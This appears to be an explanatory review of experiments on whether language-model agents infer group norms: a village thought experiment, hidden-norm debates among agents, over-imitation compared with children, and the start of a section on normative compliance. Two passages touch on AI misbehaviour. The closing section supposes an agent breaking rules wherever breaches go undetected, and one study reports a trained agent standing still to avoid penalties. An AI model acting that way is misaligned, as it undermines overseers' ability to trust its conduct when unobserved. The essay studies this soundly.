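The orders would have to change to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose three chieftains name three different crops each morning, drawn at random from the five, and the neighbors always obey Ophilia. Everyone harvests at the same time, so nobody can wait to see what the others pick. The newcomer's long-run score would then depend on what it had learned.

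| What the newcomer does | Score if each chieftain always names the same crop | Score if the crops change every morning |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what most neighbors picked yesterday | 100% | 20% |
| Sticks to a crop that once went uncriticized | 100% | 20% |
| Follows a chieftain at random | 33% | 33% |
| Follows Ophilia | 100% | 100% |

The newcomer would soon find Ophilia. Each morning, the newcomer can see what the neighbors pick and that nobody criticizes them for it, which counts against the other two chieftains. With halving, each would be down to 1/16 after four mornings.

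The critics should also stop naming the institution they obey. In one of the sample reprimands, a villager is "extremely disappointed" in another's "continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance". A newcomer that hears this needs no weights, because the critic has told it whom to obey. If the critics only said they disliked the plums, the newcomer would have to work out the connection with Ophilia from the pattern of complaints.

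The same village could test whether the newcomer notices when authority changes hands. If the neighbors switch from Ophilia to Bram after 20 mornings, the plain algorithm adapts slowly. Bram's weight has been halved 20 times, to about one millionth, so Ophilia has to be wrong on 20 mornings before he draws level with her. A simple remedy is to keep every chieftain's weight at or above 1/16 of the leader's. Bram then draws level after four mornings and takes the lead on the fifth. However, with many chieftains, the ones nobody obeys would keep some influence.

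### Did the village benefit?

Sarkar and colleagues claim that their module raises the group's welfare, but their experiments measured only which fruit the newcomer picked. They acknowledge that they didn't model the benefit of a shared crop, which they only described to the agents. They suggest that rotating crops might increase production, or that a village that specializes might get a better price at market.

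Whether the newcomer's picks would matter to the village depends on how much of the harvest must be apples before traders pay more. If all of it must be, one newcomer with a basket of plums could lose everybody the higher price. If four-fifths is enough, the five neighbors meet the target on their own, and the village gains nothing if the newcomer switches to apples. The neighbors' scripts fix which authority they follow, so the module couldn't have helped them coordinate better with one another.

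The orchard also lacks the temptation that makes cooperation difficult. The newcomer gains nothing by picking plums, so once it knows what the others will do, it has no reason to act differently. The village well is a harder case, because a farmer may know that the neighbors punish night watering and still prefer the extra water. The experiments show that the module helps a willing newcomer learn what is expected of it, but not that it would make a reluctant one comply.

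The researchers also didn't score the newcomer's own sanctions, although they present better-coordinated punishment as how the module improves welfare. To test this, they could fill a village with newcomers that all have the module, give each a private reason to prefer a different crop, and compare the total payoff, minus the losses from punishment, with that of a village of baseline agents. They acknowledge that they haven't looked closely at payoffs or at the incentives to punish and comply.

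### Would newer models need the module?

These results are for GPT-4 as of spring 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the orchard experiments with a newer model. The two closest later studies use other tasks. Li and colleagues built a world in which no chieftain announces anything and the norm never changes. Wynn and colleagues tested later modules on hidden norms that govern how members of a group write.

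The baseline is the part of the result most likely to be out of date. Its main fault was that it kept obeying Ophilia while its neighbors criticized it for doing so, and a current model might well avoid this without a module. If so, the module's advantage would disappear in the original orchard and might reappear only in harder versions, where the orders change and critics don't name the chieftain.

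It is also unclear which part of the module was responsible for its effect. Before every harvest, the module made GPT-4 ask whether the neighbors would criticize its next action, and it also kept weights for the chieftains. Perhaps the question alone would have been enough. A third newcomer that asked the question but kept no weights could have settled this. A researcher could now add one at little expense, since the original experiments used a little over $300 worth of GPT-4.

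Some newer evidence suggests that finding the right authority would be valuable. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without breaking the norm in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the norm from what it saw, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. A newcomer that has identified Ophilia is similarly told the day's rule in a single sentence every morning. But the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol only one version of the norm, while in Skymeadow, Bram and Cora would have been giving it different orders at the same time.

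## Can language models learn an unfamiliar rule from being excluded?

In Skymeadow, the newcomer could hear what each chieftain wanted, and an angry neighbor might tell it which chieftain it had ignored. Wynn and colleagues tested newcomers that get neither kind of help. Their experiment tests whether a newcomer can infer a rule from how the members write and from whether they answer. It can't test whether the newcomer picks the right authority, because no institution announces anything.

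### A debate with an unstated rule

Three agents debate multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning. The two background agents run on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, and the newcomer runs on Google's small model Gemma-3 4B. Each agent first answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. Over the next three rounds, the agents read one another's latest messages and revise their answers.

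The researchers tell the background agents a norm, for example that every message must include a smiley face, but don't tell the newcomer. In each round, the software checks whether the newcomer's latest message complies with the norm. If it does, the newcomer receives the background agents' answers and reasoning. If it doesn't, the background agents reply only "No response."

The norm stays the same for 50 questions, so the newcomer has up to 150 rounds to learn it. The newcomer always takes part in the last round of each debate. In earlier rounds, the chance that it only watches the background agents talk to each other falls from 100% on the first question to zero on the last, and it falls fastest early on.

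The newcomer's instructions are to keep its messages under 200 words and, if the others avoid discussion, to find constructive ways of restarting it. The instructions don't mention a norm. As in Skymeadow, the language model itself doesn't change during the experiment.

### Why use arbitrary norms?

Wynn and colleagues chose 48 norms that a newcomer couldn't guess from general knowledge of how people behave. A model that follows a familiar norm, such as greeting strangers politely, may have learned it from its training data rather than from the group. Ten of the norms use made-up words. A message might have to begin with "gramblix", end with "klomble", or use "drendal" in place of "and". The other 38 come from a collection that researchers use to test whether models follow instructions. They include writing fewer than 30 words, using a dagger symbol and ending with a farewell.

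Some of these 38 norms are already familiar. One is opening with "Great question!", as chatbots are known to do, and another is the phrase "As an AI language model". A newcomer can also follow a norm by accident. In the researchers' table, the norm newcomers followed most often was to write at least three paragraphs (a rate of 0.658), which many ordinary answers would do anyway. The rate for exactly three paragraphs was only 0.214.

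The made-up words provide the clearest evidence of learning, since nobody writes "gramblix" by accident.

### One memory and four modules

The simplest newcomer has only a memory, which is a record in its prompt of the last ten debates. The record includes each question, what the newcomer sent and what it received. The newcomer writes its own messages, and nobody tells it to look for a norm.

The other newcomers have a normative module that rewrites each draft before the background agents see it. The module can run on a more capable model than the newcomer, so Gemma-3 4B works on the question while the module's model has to learn the norm.

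| Module | What it sees | What it infers | What it does to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Past conversations between background agents | Nothing that it writes down | Edits it to match the patterns in those conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Past conversations between background agents | A description of the norm in one or two sentences | Edits it to fit the description |
| Contrastive | Those conversations, and exchanges in which the newcomer got no useful reply | A rule that the background agents follow and the newcomer breaks | Edits it to fit the rule |
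| Theory of Mind | Messages from the background agents and from the newcomer | Its own best guess, what each background agent seems to believe, and a conclusion that combines them | Edits it to fit the conclusion |

*Theory of mind* is the psychologist's term for the ability to work out what others believe. The module of that name makes five calls to its language model after every debate. In one call, the model lists differences between the background agents' messages and the newcomer's. In another, it states the newcomer's best guess at the norm and the newcomer's remaining doubts. The module then makes one call for each background agent, to estimate what that agent thinks the norm is and how strongly the agent is teaching or enforcing it. In the last call, the model criticizes the old guess and writes a new one.

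However, the software pools the background agents' messages without labeling who wrote each one, so the module has to estimate one agent's beliefs from messages it can't attribute to that agent. This may do little harm, since both agents know the same norm, but it makes the separate estimates rather redundant.

Adding more reasoning of this kind didn't help much either. In a smaller test with six norms, Wynn and colleagues extended the module to ask what the background agents believed about the newcomer. The newcomer's compliance rose from 20.0% to 21.1%, a change far smaller than the standard error of about 15 percentage points. The extension also raised the number of calls from five to seven.

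### From "therefore" to "plok"

This example shows how a module could use exclusion to learn the norm that messages must say "plok" and never "therefore". The messages are invented, but the steps are those of the Contrastive module.

The newcomer writes, "The mass doubles, therefore the answer is C", and both background agents reply "No response." The module prompts its language model to judge whether these replies address the question. They don't, so the module records the exchange as a violation. It already has conversations in which the background agents wrote sentences such as "Both curves shift, plok the price is uncertain."

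The module then compares the two sets and looks for the simplest rule that explains the difference. It might conclude that every message must contain the word "plok", and edit the next draft to "Plok! The mass doubles, therefore the answer is C." The background agents still don't respond, because the message also contains "therefore".

This second silence is useful because it gives the module a message that obeyed its old rule and still failed. The module is instructed to check that rule against both sets. If it finds that no background agent ever writes "therefore", it can revise the rule to "say *plok* instead of *therefore*". The newcomer's next message is "The mass doubles, plok the answer is C", and the newcomer can then read the others' reasoning.

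The module could go wrong at any of these steps. It might wrongly infer that the norm is about short sentences, or find the right rule and then miss a "therefore" while editing. Wynn and colleagues found that the Contrastive module learned some substitutions extremely well, but there were many other norms it never followed.

### Which newcomers followed the norms?

Wynn and colleagues measured the share of rounds in which the newcomer's message complied. That share covers all 50 questions, including the early ones when the newcomer mostly watched, so a slow learner gets a low score even if it always complies by the end.

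Newcomers with only a memory largely failed, even when they ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model from Anthropic. The modules did better, but their success depended heavily on the model that ran them:

| Model that ran the module | All norms | Inserting one item | Repeating a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.685 | 0.832 | 0.527 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.358 | 0.519 | 0.191 |
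| GPT-5 nano | 0.345 | 0.467 | 0.153 |

Direct Edit was the best module, averaging 0.614 across the three models. Infer + Edit was the least reliable, scoring 0.633 with Gemma 4 31B but only 0.119 with GPT-5 nano and 0.059 with Qwen3 8B. This is probably because all its edits depend on its description of the norm. If it describes the norm as "give clear reasons", every later edit will leave out the dagger symbol, whereas Direct Edit can copy the dagger without describing it. The other two modules must have averaged about 0.48 between them, assuming the researchers gave every combination of module and model equal weight.

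The type of norm mattered about as much as the module:

| What the norm requires | Average | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol, emoji or fixed phrase anywhere | 0.608 | A check mark (0.790) |
| A made-up word in a fixed place | About 0.45 | Begin with "gramblix" |
| A word at least a certain number of times | 0.418 | "AI" at least three times |
| A property of the whole message | 0.317 | Fewer than 30 words |
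| A made-up word instead of a real one | 0.301 | "Drendal" for "and" (0.152) |
| A word exactly a certain number of times | 0.172 | "True" exactly twice (0.059) |

A newcomer can satisfy the easiest norms by adding one thing to a finished message, but the harder ones apply to every part of the message. For example, a single leftover "and" breaks the "drendal" norm. Suppose a module has learned this norm and has a 0.9 probability of replacing each "and". If a draft contains five, the module would replace all of them only 59% of the time.

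Exact counts are also harder to infer. If every background message contains "true" twice, the obvious guess is that messages must mention truth. To find the actual norm, a module has to count the word in each message and infer that using it once or three times would violate the norm. Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.276 on exact counts.

The scores alone can't show whether a module failed to find a norm or failed to apply it. The researchers could separate the two by giving the module the correct description and measuring how often it still broke the norm. The study already provides some evidence, because its background agents also run on GPT-5 nano and the design relies on them to follow the norm once they know it. If they do so consistently, GPT-5 nano's low score inside the modules must come mostly from not finding the norm.

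One result is especially hard to explain if the model understood the norms. When Qwen3 8B ran Direct Edit, the newcomer began its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time when that was the norm, but began them with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the norm instead. The norms differ only in the made-up word, so a newcomer that understood that messages must begin with a special word should follow both about equally often. Wynn and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the model splits the words into pieces, the templates it learned in training, or the conversations it happened to see.

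### Was it the exclusion that taught them?

Direct Edit uses only the messages that background agents write to each other, not whether anyone answered the newcomer. It still scored higher than the two modules that also use the newcomer's failures, so the best result in the study came from copying insiders, not from learning through exclusion.

Like a scolding in Skymeadow, silence rules out very little. Even if the newcomer knew the list of 48 norms, and an ordinary message happened to satisfy three of them, "No response." would still leave 45. But two background messages about different questions that both start with "gramblix" make the norm almost obvious.

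The newcomer could learn more from silence if it planned its messages as tests. A message that satisfied half of the possible norms would cut the list in half whether or not anyone answered, so six such messages could identify one norm among 48. Some norms are incompatible, since a message can't begin with both "gramblix" and "zorbax", but a newcomer could try 20 symbols at once and then drop half of them. None of the four modules chooses messages based on what it would learn from the reply. Wynn and colleagues leave to future work the related question of how a newcomer should choose when to watch and when to take part.

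This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose models learned mainly from their own violations and little from watching. The results may differ because most norms in the debate require members to do something odd, so every compliant message displays the norm, whereas many of Li and colleagues' norms are prohibitions, such as not leaving by the left door. An agent that leaves by the right door or merely passes a table is complying, but neither action reveals what the group forbids. To learn a prohibition by watching, a newcomer needs to see a violation or notice that something people would normally do never happens.

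Exclusion should also matter more when members have habits that nobody enforces, since an agent can't tell a habit from a rule just by copying them. Wynn and colleagues tested this in separate experiments.

### Did following the norm lead to better answers?

Newcomers that followed the norm more often also answered more questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues show this in a plot but don't state the size of the gain. They report that the accuracy of the newcomer with only a memory stayed below 0.3, well below the accuracy in a control experiment where the background agents shared their reasoning whether or not the newcomer followed the norm. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 0.1.

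A newcomer that gains access can read the reasoning of two other agents and may score higher by adopting their answer, without reasoning any better itself. The researchers stopped at three rounds because most of the improvement in an unrestricted debate had come by then.

Gemma-3 4B receives no reward for a correct answer, so access to the debate, which Wynn and colleagues describe as an incentive to learn the norm, is an incentive only in a loose sense. The experiment measures whether the newcomer can find the norm, and it reveals little about how hard a model would try if correct answers were rewarded.

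As in the orchard, agents have almost no incentive to break the norm. The main exceptions are length limits, because an agent that must write fewer than 30 words has little room to explain itself.

### How much help did the modules get?

Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit mechanism for working out norms. But the modules had several advantages over the newcomer that had only a memory, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages.

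The instructions for Infer + Edit, Contrastive and Theory of Mind state that the other agents follow a hidden rule, and those for Direct Edit are to match the others' style. By contrast, the newcomer with only a memory might reasonably take "No response." for a technical fault.

The prompts for Contrastive and Theory of Mind also contain hints about what to look for. They mention required symbols, formatting and word placement, and direct the model toward superficial patterns. This rules out many explanations that someone in a real group would have to consider.

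Some of the hints can mislead the model. The Theory of Mind prompt includes instructions to ignore differences in length and to check that every message from the newcomer breaks the proposed rule. When the norm is to write fewer than 30 words, the first instruction can only hurt. The second may lead the module to reject a correct rule once the newcomer has learned to follow it. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

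The Contrastive module's editing prompt specifies plain text with no special characters, although many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. This may partly explain why, with Qwen3 8B, the module included a star symbol in 79.2% of rounds but never a star emoji.

The models also differed. Wynn and colleagues ran the modules on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano, and they name Claude Sonnet only as a newcomer without a module. Sonnet's failure shows that a capable model with a record of past debates doesn't necessarily start looking for a norm. But Sonnet might have done quite well if the researchers had added one sentence to its instructions saying that the others ignore anyone who breaks an unwritten rule. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Sonnet needed a module or only that sentence.

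The results for individual norms are also inconsistent, so small differences between norms probably aren't worth interpreting. The list of norms contains 48 entries, but the table of results by norm contains 71, and 20 of the 23 extra norms have rates below 0.1. The shared entries don't match the text either. The check mark norm has a rate of 0.545 in the table and 0.790 in the text. The table's entries for the 48 listed norms average about 0.36, while the averages by model imply about 0.46. The table might include newcomers without a module, which would lower its averages, but its caption doesn't mention them. The broad pattern is the same in the table and the text, since symbols are easy and exact counts are hard in both.

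Finally, the group is unusually easy to learn from. It has only one newcomer and one type of task. Both background agents run on the same model and agree completely about the norm. They never overlook a violation, and they ignore the newcomer only for violations, whereas people in a real group may be silent just because they are busy.

### Other tests of learning from a group

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gives a model the transcript of a group chat in which the other participants demonstrate a hidden norm. The last message requires a reply that reveals whether the model has picked up the norm. The study tests eight models and varies how explicit the instructions are, which is the comparison needed to follow up on Claude Sonnet's result. But the model replies to a prepared transcript, so it cannot break the norm, be ignored and try again.

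Li and colleagues do give their newcomers this chance, and they tested more capable models. The study's 50 norms cover where agents may go, when they may move, how they queue and how they share seats. As in the debates, success depended on the type of norm. When the norm restricted where agents could go, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the task without a violation in 69.4% of episodes. When it prescribed the shape of a queue, Opus 5 did so in 66.7% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 20.8%. Four small open models, including a version of Qwen3 8B that can process images, almost never succeeded with any type of norm.

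The stronger models' beliefs about the norm improved quickly over the first 50 of 200 steps and then barely changed, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized. They seem to have settled on an incomplete rule. People can do better, but the human result of 88.0% uses only the best performance among the about four people who attempted each norm, so it doesn't describe a typical person.

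An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from penalties. One of the conventional learning agents that Li and colleagues trained from scratch completed its task every time without penalties for violations or collisions. With penalties, its success rate fell to 10.7%. It chose to wait on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of episodes it only waited. An agent that doesn't know what it is being punished for can avoid punishment by standing still. Wynn and colleagues' newcomer can't solve its problem by doing nothing, because staying silent wouldn't get it into the debate.

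Training models for this task has had limited success so far. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on others of the same type. Training it to judge whether another agent's move was a violation raised its accuracy on unfamiliar norms from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would score 50%. But the model still failed every episode when it had to enter a group, learn the norm and act on it. Also training it to choose permitted actions raised its success rate to 13.7%.

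The difference may come from who gathers the evidence. In the judging task, the model receives a history that usually contains enough evidence to identify the norm. A newcomer has to produce much of its own evidence by acting, and if it acts on a wrong guess, it may never see evidence that the guess was wrong.

All these tests also assume that the group reacts to violations. That may not be true where agents mostly interact with other agents. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Do Agents Repair When Challenged — or Just Reply?* by comparing Moltbook, a live forum for AI agents, with five Reddit communities.

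## Can language models tell an enforced rule from a habit?

Even in a group that reacts to every violation, a newcomer can mistake a habit for a rule. Suppose a village requires everyone to wear a hat at the well. One farmer also whistles while she fills her bucket, and another always carries a red basket, but nobody would mind if they stopped. If a newcomer copies all three behaviors, nobody has a reason to correct her, so she may go on whistling for years without learning that only the hat is required.

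Wynn and colleagues call this difficulty the *attribution problem*. It hardly arose in the debates described so far, because the smiley face or the word "gramblix" was usually the only odd thing the background agents' messages shared. A module could do well by copying whatever looked odd, and it would have scored the same whether it treated the pattern as an enforced rule or a habit. This is probably why Direct Edit did best on isolated norms even though it didn't use sanctions.

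### Adding habits to the debate

In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents habits in addition to the shared norm. They took the habits from the same list as the norms, but the newcomer never lost access for leaving out a habit. In one community, every message had to include a lightning bolt, while a star symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" were optional. The researchers counted a newcomer's message as *over-imitation*, meaning copying behavior that neither the task nor an enforced rule requires, if it contained any of the habits.

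The researchers plot the rates for each module and model but don't state the numbers. They report that the better a newcomer followed the norm, the more it over-imitated, and that many newcomers copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which the researchers designed to take sanctions into account, still over-imitated, though somewhat less than Infer + Edit.

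A module might copy a star because it believes that stars are compulsory or because it edits carelessly. Three of the modules write down the rule they have inferred, so the researchers could check:

| Module | Actual norm | Rule the module wrote down |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of Mind | A lightning bolt | Use lightning bolts, stars, "side" and "velmish" |
| Infer + Edit | A light bulb | Use light bulbs and stars, with frequent phrases such as "side note" |
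| Contrastive | A star | Use "velmish" |
| Infer + Edit | "As an AI language model" | Use that phrase, and reason clearly in line with economic or scientific principles |

The first module's rule even gives each item an invented purpose, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points in lists. The Contrastive module's rule omits the norm and keeps a habit. The extra requirement in the last example isn't one of the habits the researchers planted, so their measure of over-imitation doesn't count it.

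Newcomers whose modules described the norm more accurately also over-imitated more. This is because a module that lists everything unusual is more likely to include the norm than one that lists a single item, but it also includes more habits.

### How a newcomer could tell them apart

A behavior that one accepted member lacks can't be required of all members. If one background agent uses stars and the other gets answers without them, stars aren't the norm. A single accepted message without a star is enough to show this, even if the newcomer doesn't know who wrote it. This inference works in the debate because the norm applies equally to everyone. It could fail in a real village, where people might let an elder go bareheaded but not a newcomer.

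Observation can't settle the matter if all the members share a habit. The newcomer then has to leave something out and see what happens. Suppose it knows that exactly one of the four behaviors is required. It can find out which in two messages by testing half of the remaining candidates each time:

| First message: lightning bolt and star | Second message | Answered | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
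| Answered | Lightning bolt only | The lightning bolt is required | The star is required |
| Not answered | "Side" only | "Side" is required | "Velmish" is required |

Two messages are no longer enough if the group might require several of the behaviors at once, because there are 15 possible combinations and two replies can distinguish only four. A safer plan is to send a message with all four behaviors, which is certain to get an answer, and then leave out one at a time. If the others still answer when the star is missing, the newcomer can drop the star for good. The newcomer needs at most four of these tests out of its 150 rounds.

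A newcomer that includes all four behaviors in every message never gets this evidence, because its messages always comply and always get an answer. The answers don't show whether all four behaviors are compulsory or only some of them. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future modules should check whether the group would have penalized a message that lacked a particular behavior.

The four existing modules could learn different things from such a test. Direct Edit and Infer + Edit could rule out a habit that only one member has, but they never receive the newcomer's own trials. The Contrastive module collects the newcomer's failures. If a message with a star, "side" and "velmish" goes unanswered, the module can infer that something else is required. But its instructions describe the newcomer's transcripts as violations, so it may not make good use of the successes. The Theory of Mind module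 receives the newcomer's messages without reliable labels for which ones the others accepted. The newcomer with only a memory has the most suitable record, but no instruction to look for a rule in it.

The prompts for two of the modules do include the simpler check. The Theory of Mind prompt tells the model to find what appears in *every* background message, and the Contrastive prompt for revising a rule has the model check whether every background message satisfies it. If only one agent used stars, either check should have eliminated them. Yet the Theory of Mind module kept the star, "side" and "velmish" in its rule. This is the best support for the researchers' view that the models imitate without working out what the group enforces, since the module had both the evidence and the instruction to use it.

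The background agents may have picked up each other's habits, which could explain this result. They are language models too, and they read each other's messages throughout the debate. If one agent's stars spread to the other, nearly every message would contain a star, and the check would no longer eliminate the star habit. The researchers could rule this out by counting how often each background agent displayed the other's habits, but they don't report that count.

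### Do the rates exaggerate the copying?

The comparison between norm-following and over-imitation is uneven, because a newcomer has one norm to follow but several habits to copy. Suppose a module includes the lightning bolt in 60% of its messages and each of three habits in only 30%, independently of one another. The chance that a message contains at least one habit is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 66%.

By the researchers' measure, this newcomer copies habits more often than it follows the norm, although it is twice as likely to use the lightning bolt as to copy any particular habit. Comparing the norm with each habit separately would be fairer.

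Some of the copying may also be accidental, since an ordinary answer about geometry or politics may well contain the word "side". The researchers could measure how often this happens by putting the same newcomer in a group without that habit, but they don't describe such a baseline.

The newcomer's own language model may be another source of the copied habits. Gemma-3 4B writes the draft, and once it has access to the debate, it reads messages full of the members' habits. A small model may easily pick up stars and odd words from its prompt before any module edits the draft. This could also explain why over-imitation rose with norm-following, because newcomers that followed the norm read more of these messages. Comparing the drafts with the edited versions would show which step introduced the habits. But the newcomer's model can't be the whole explanation, since the module's model wrote the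 faulty rules.

Direct Edit's over-imitation doesn't show that the model behind it would fail to recognize a rule if asked to find one. Its instructions are only to match the others' style, and a star that one member always uses is part of that style, so Direct Edit is following its instructions when it adds the star.

Copying everything may also be sensible. If a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that stars are required, and being excluded is 100 times as bad as typing a star, it should type the star. Extra symbols did the newcomer no harm in this experiment, so the researchers had to give copying a downside to find out whether models could be more selective.

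### A sonnet before every answer

Wynn and colleagues replaced the short habits with ten long ones, including opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, and splitting the reasoning into at least twelve numbered steps. They also capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and told both the newcomer and its module about the cap.

The 200-word cap leaves little room for these habits. A newcomer that writes the sonnet, at fourteen lines of eight words, uses 112 words and has 88 left for the question and the norm. Writing twenty-six sentences of six words each would leave 44. A newcomer that recognized these as habits could skip them without losing anything.

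Accuracy and norm-following instead fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than 50% with every module. The researchers conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation, and that making imitation costly suppressed it without making it more selective.

The falls in norm-following and answer quality aren't independent evidence, because a newcomer that stops following the norm loses access to the others' reasoning and will probably answer worse for that reason alone. It's also unclear whether the models kept copying. The researchers infer that they did because the combinations that over-imitated most in the first experiment fell furthest in the second. But those combinations had also followed the norm best, so they had the furthest to fall. A count of the sonnets would have been more convincing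 evidence of copying.

Compliance with the norm could also have fallen for other reasons. If the software cuts messages off at 200 words, a module that has identified the norm but copies a long opening may lose the part of its message that follows the norm, especially if the norm concerns the last word. The module may also never have identified the norm. The cap applies to the newcomer and not to the background agents, so they could write at length, and a lightning bolt is harder to notice after 26 alliterative sentences than in a short paragraph. A module that missed it would score badly even if it copied nothing.

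The word cap may not have been new, since the newcomer's standard instructions already ask for fewer than 200 words. If the same limit applied in the first experiment, the main changes were the length of the habits and the warning to the modules. Six of the ten long habits are ways of laying out reasoning that language models often use anyway, such as bullet points, checklists and labeled sections.

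To separate these possibilities, the researchers could vary the cap and the habits independently:

| | Short habits | Long habits |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | How much do newcomers copy when copying is free? | Do long messages hide the norm? |
| 200-word cap, stated to newcomer and module | Does the cap do harm by itself? | Do newcomers copy less when copying leaves no room for the answer? |

The researchers should count each habit separately in each case, both before and after any text is cut off. If newcomers with long habits did just as badly without a cap, the extra text that copying requires couldn't be the reason. If they did well without a cap and kept writing sonnets with one, the researchers' conclusion would be much stronger.

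A simpler test would skip the debate, give the module's model a list of 20 messages, each marked as answered or ignored, and ask which of the four behaviors the group requires. If the model still named all four, it would be unable to tell a rule from a habit. If it named only the lightning bolt, it could recognize an enforced rule from clear evidence, and its difficulty in the debates would be in collecting that evidence or applying it while editing. The answer might well differ between models. None of the three that ran the modules is among the most capable, so the debate results don't justify a conclusion about language models in general.

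### Do children know better?

Wynn and colleagues contrast their models with children. They write that children copy unnecessary actions because they take the actions for norms, and copy less when there is a reason not to. Psychologists have studied this kind of copying since 2005, when Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy these steps. When the box was transparent and the steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees left them out, but the three- and four-year-old children kept copying them.

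Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from doing this. They trained 63 children, aged three to five, to spot useless actions. An experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, and the children earned praise for saying that the feather was silly. He then retrieved a toy turtle from an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, also using useless actions, told the child to get the turtle out "however you want", and left the room.

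The training seemed mostly ineffective. The researchers compared these children with 62 others who had never seen a demonstration. The odds that a child would perform the useless action were 147 times as high after the demonstration for one object, and about 22 and 5 times as high for the other two. The children who were best at spotting silly actions during training copied as much as the rest.

Lyons and colleagues then told the children that the study was over. The experimenter pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying declined significantly on only one of the three objects, and even there it remained well above the untrained group's level. In another experiment, the researchers warned 29 new children that the adult might do something silly and told them to leave it out. The warning made no significant difference, though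 about 15 children per object may be too few to detect a moderate one.

The researchers propose that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works. On this view, a child who pulls out a useless bolt believes the bolt matters and is not trying to please anyone. The untrained children's results show that the objects weren't too hard to open. But a child can open a box by fiddling with the part nearest the turtle without knowing what every other part does, so a useless bolt may still have looked useful.

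Other psychologists think that children learn a norm. A 2011 paper by Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Johanna Persson is titled *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning*. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) describe a version of this view in which children understand that tapping the box doesn't open it, but regard the tapping as part of the activity, much as people clink glasses before they drink.

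Evidence from familiar objects supports this second view. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that 62% of the children in its sample copied an unnecessary action at least once, and that older children copied more. Children who copied an action later rated it as more irrational than non-copiers did, which is hard to explain if they copied it because they thought it worked. But they might have copied a silly action for fun or to please the adult, so this result doesn't prove that they saw it as a rule.

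People copy useless steps even when there is no experimenter to please. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, visitors to a zoo watched someone they took for another visitor open a transparent box with some useless steps and then walk away. Most of the children and most of the adults copied the steps when they tried the box themselves.

In these studies, people look much less selective than the contrast with language models suggests. Children copied useless actions after training, after a warning and when they thought nobody was testing them. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that children and adults sometimes copy irrelevant actions even when doing so puts their goal at risk. A newcomer that writes a sonnet and runs out of room for the answer makes roughly the same mistake.

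People can still be selective about what they copy. For research on cost, Wynn and colleagues rely on a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, which found that preschoolers copied fewer irrelevant actions when copying had a material cost. Even in the turtle study, children found easier ways to perform a useless step. The step was to turn a basket, and 78% of the children who copied it after seeing it done with an awkward handle found an easier way to turn the basket.

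Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *'Over-imitation'*, reviewed 54 studies and concluded that over-imitation is flexible and usually useful, because it depends on the task, the action and the person who demonstrates it. They also think that laboratories may inflate it, because a child who sees an adult do something obviously pointless without explanation may assume that the adult wants it repeated. A language model with a prompt full of sample conversations might respond similarly, at least in that examples in a prompt are usually there to be followed.

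The rates are also hard to compare. In *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) point out that many studies score only whether a child reproduced an action, so one tap counts the same as five. Studies also differ in their prizes, the wording of their instructions and the child's earlier contact with the demonstrator. These differences make it difficult to compare two groups of children, and even harder to compare children with a program that edits text.

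More importantly, the turtle study had no enforced rule for children to find. Nobody refused to give a child the turtle for leaving out the useless step, so the study can't show whether children separate rules from habits better than language models do. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* comes a little closer to testing this, because its four- to seven-year-olds saw one person use an inefficient method and another use a more efficient one, which showed them that the inefficient method wasn't necessary. The six- and seven-year-olds still imitated more when they learned that the person with the inefficient method had been taught how to use the box.

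A fair comparison would need several demonstrators who all tap the box before opening it, while one also hums and another spins around. A puppet would hand over the turtle only to a child who had tapped. Researchers could then count how many children hum and how many stop after getting the turtle without humming. They could also test whether children stop sooner if humming reduces their time to play with the turtle.

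## Is an agent that predicts punishment well also trustworthy?

A newcomer that can tell the hat rule from the whistling knows which acts the village punishes. It can use this knowledge to keep the rules, or to work out when it can safely break them. In the debates and in Li and colleagues' simulated world, the software detected every breach, so those tests couldn't show whether a newcomer would keep the rules or look for safe chances to break them.

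In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell distinguish normative competence from normative compliance. Normative competence is the ability to pursue goals within a group by anticipating and avoiding its sanctions. Normative compliance means keeping to the group's classification even where a breach would go unpunished. They regard a competent agent as effective and a compliant one as trustworthy.

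### The definitions in symbols

The formulas here are reconstructions from the paper's verbal definitions. The setting is a *Markov game*, in which several agents act at each step and their actions affect what situation they face next. The group has two things that a newcomer needs to learn:

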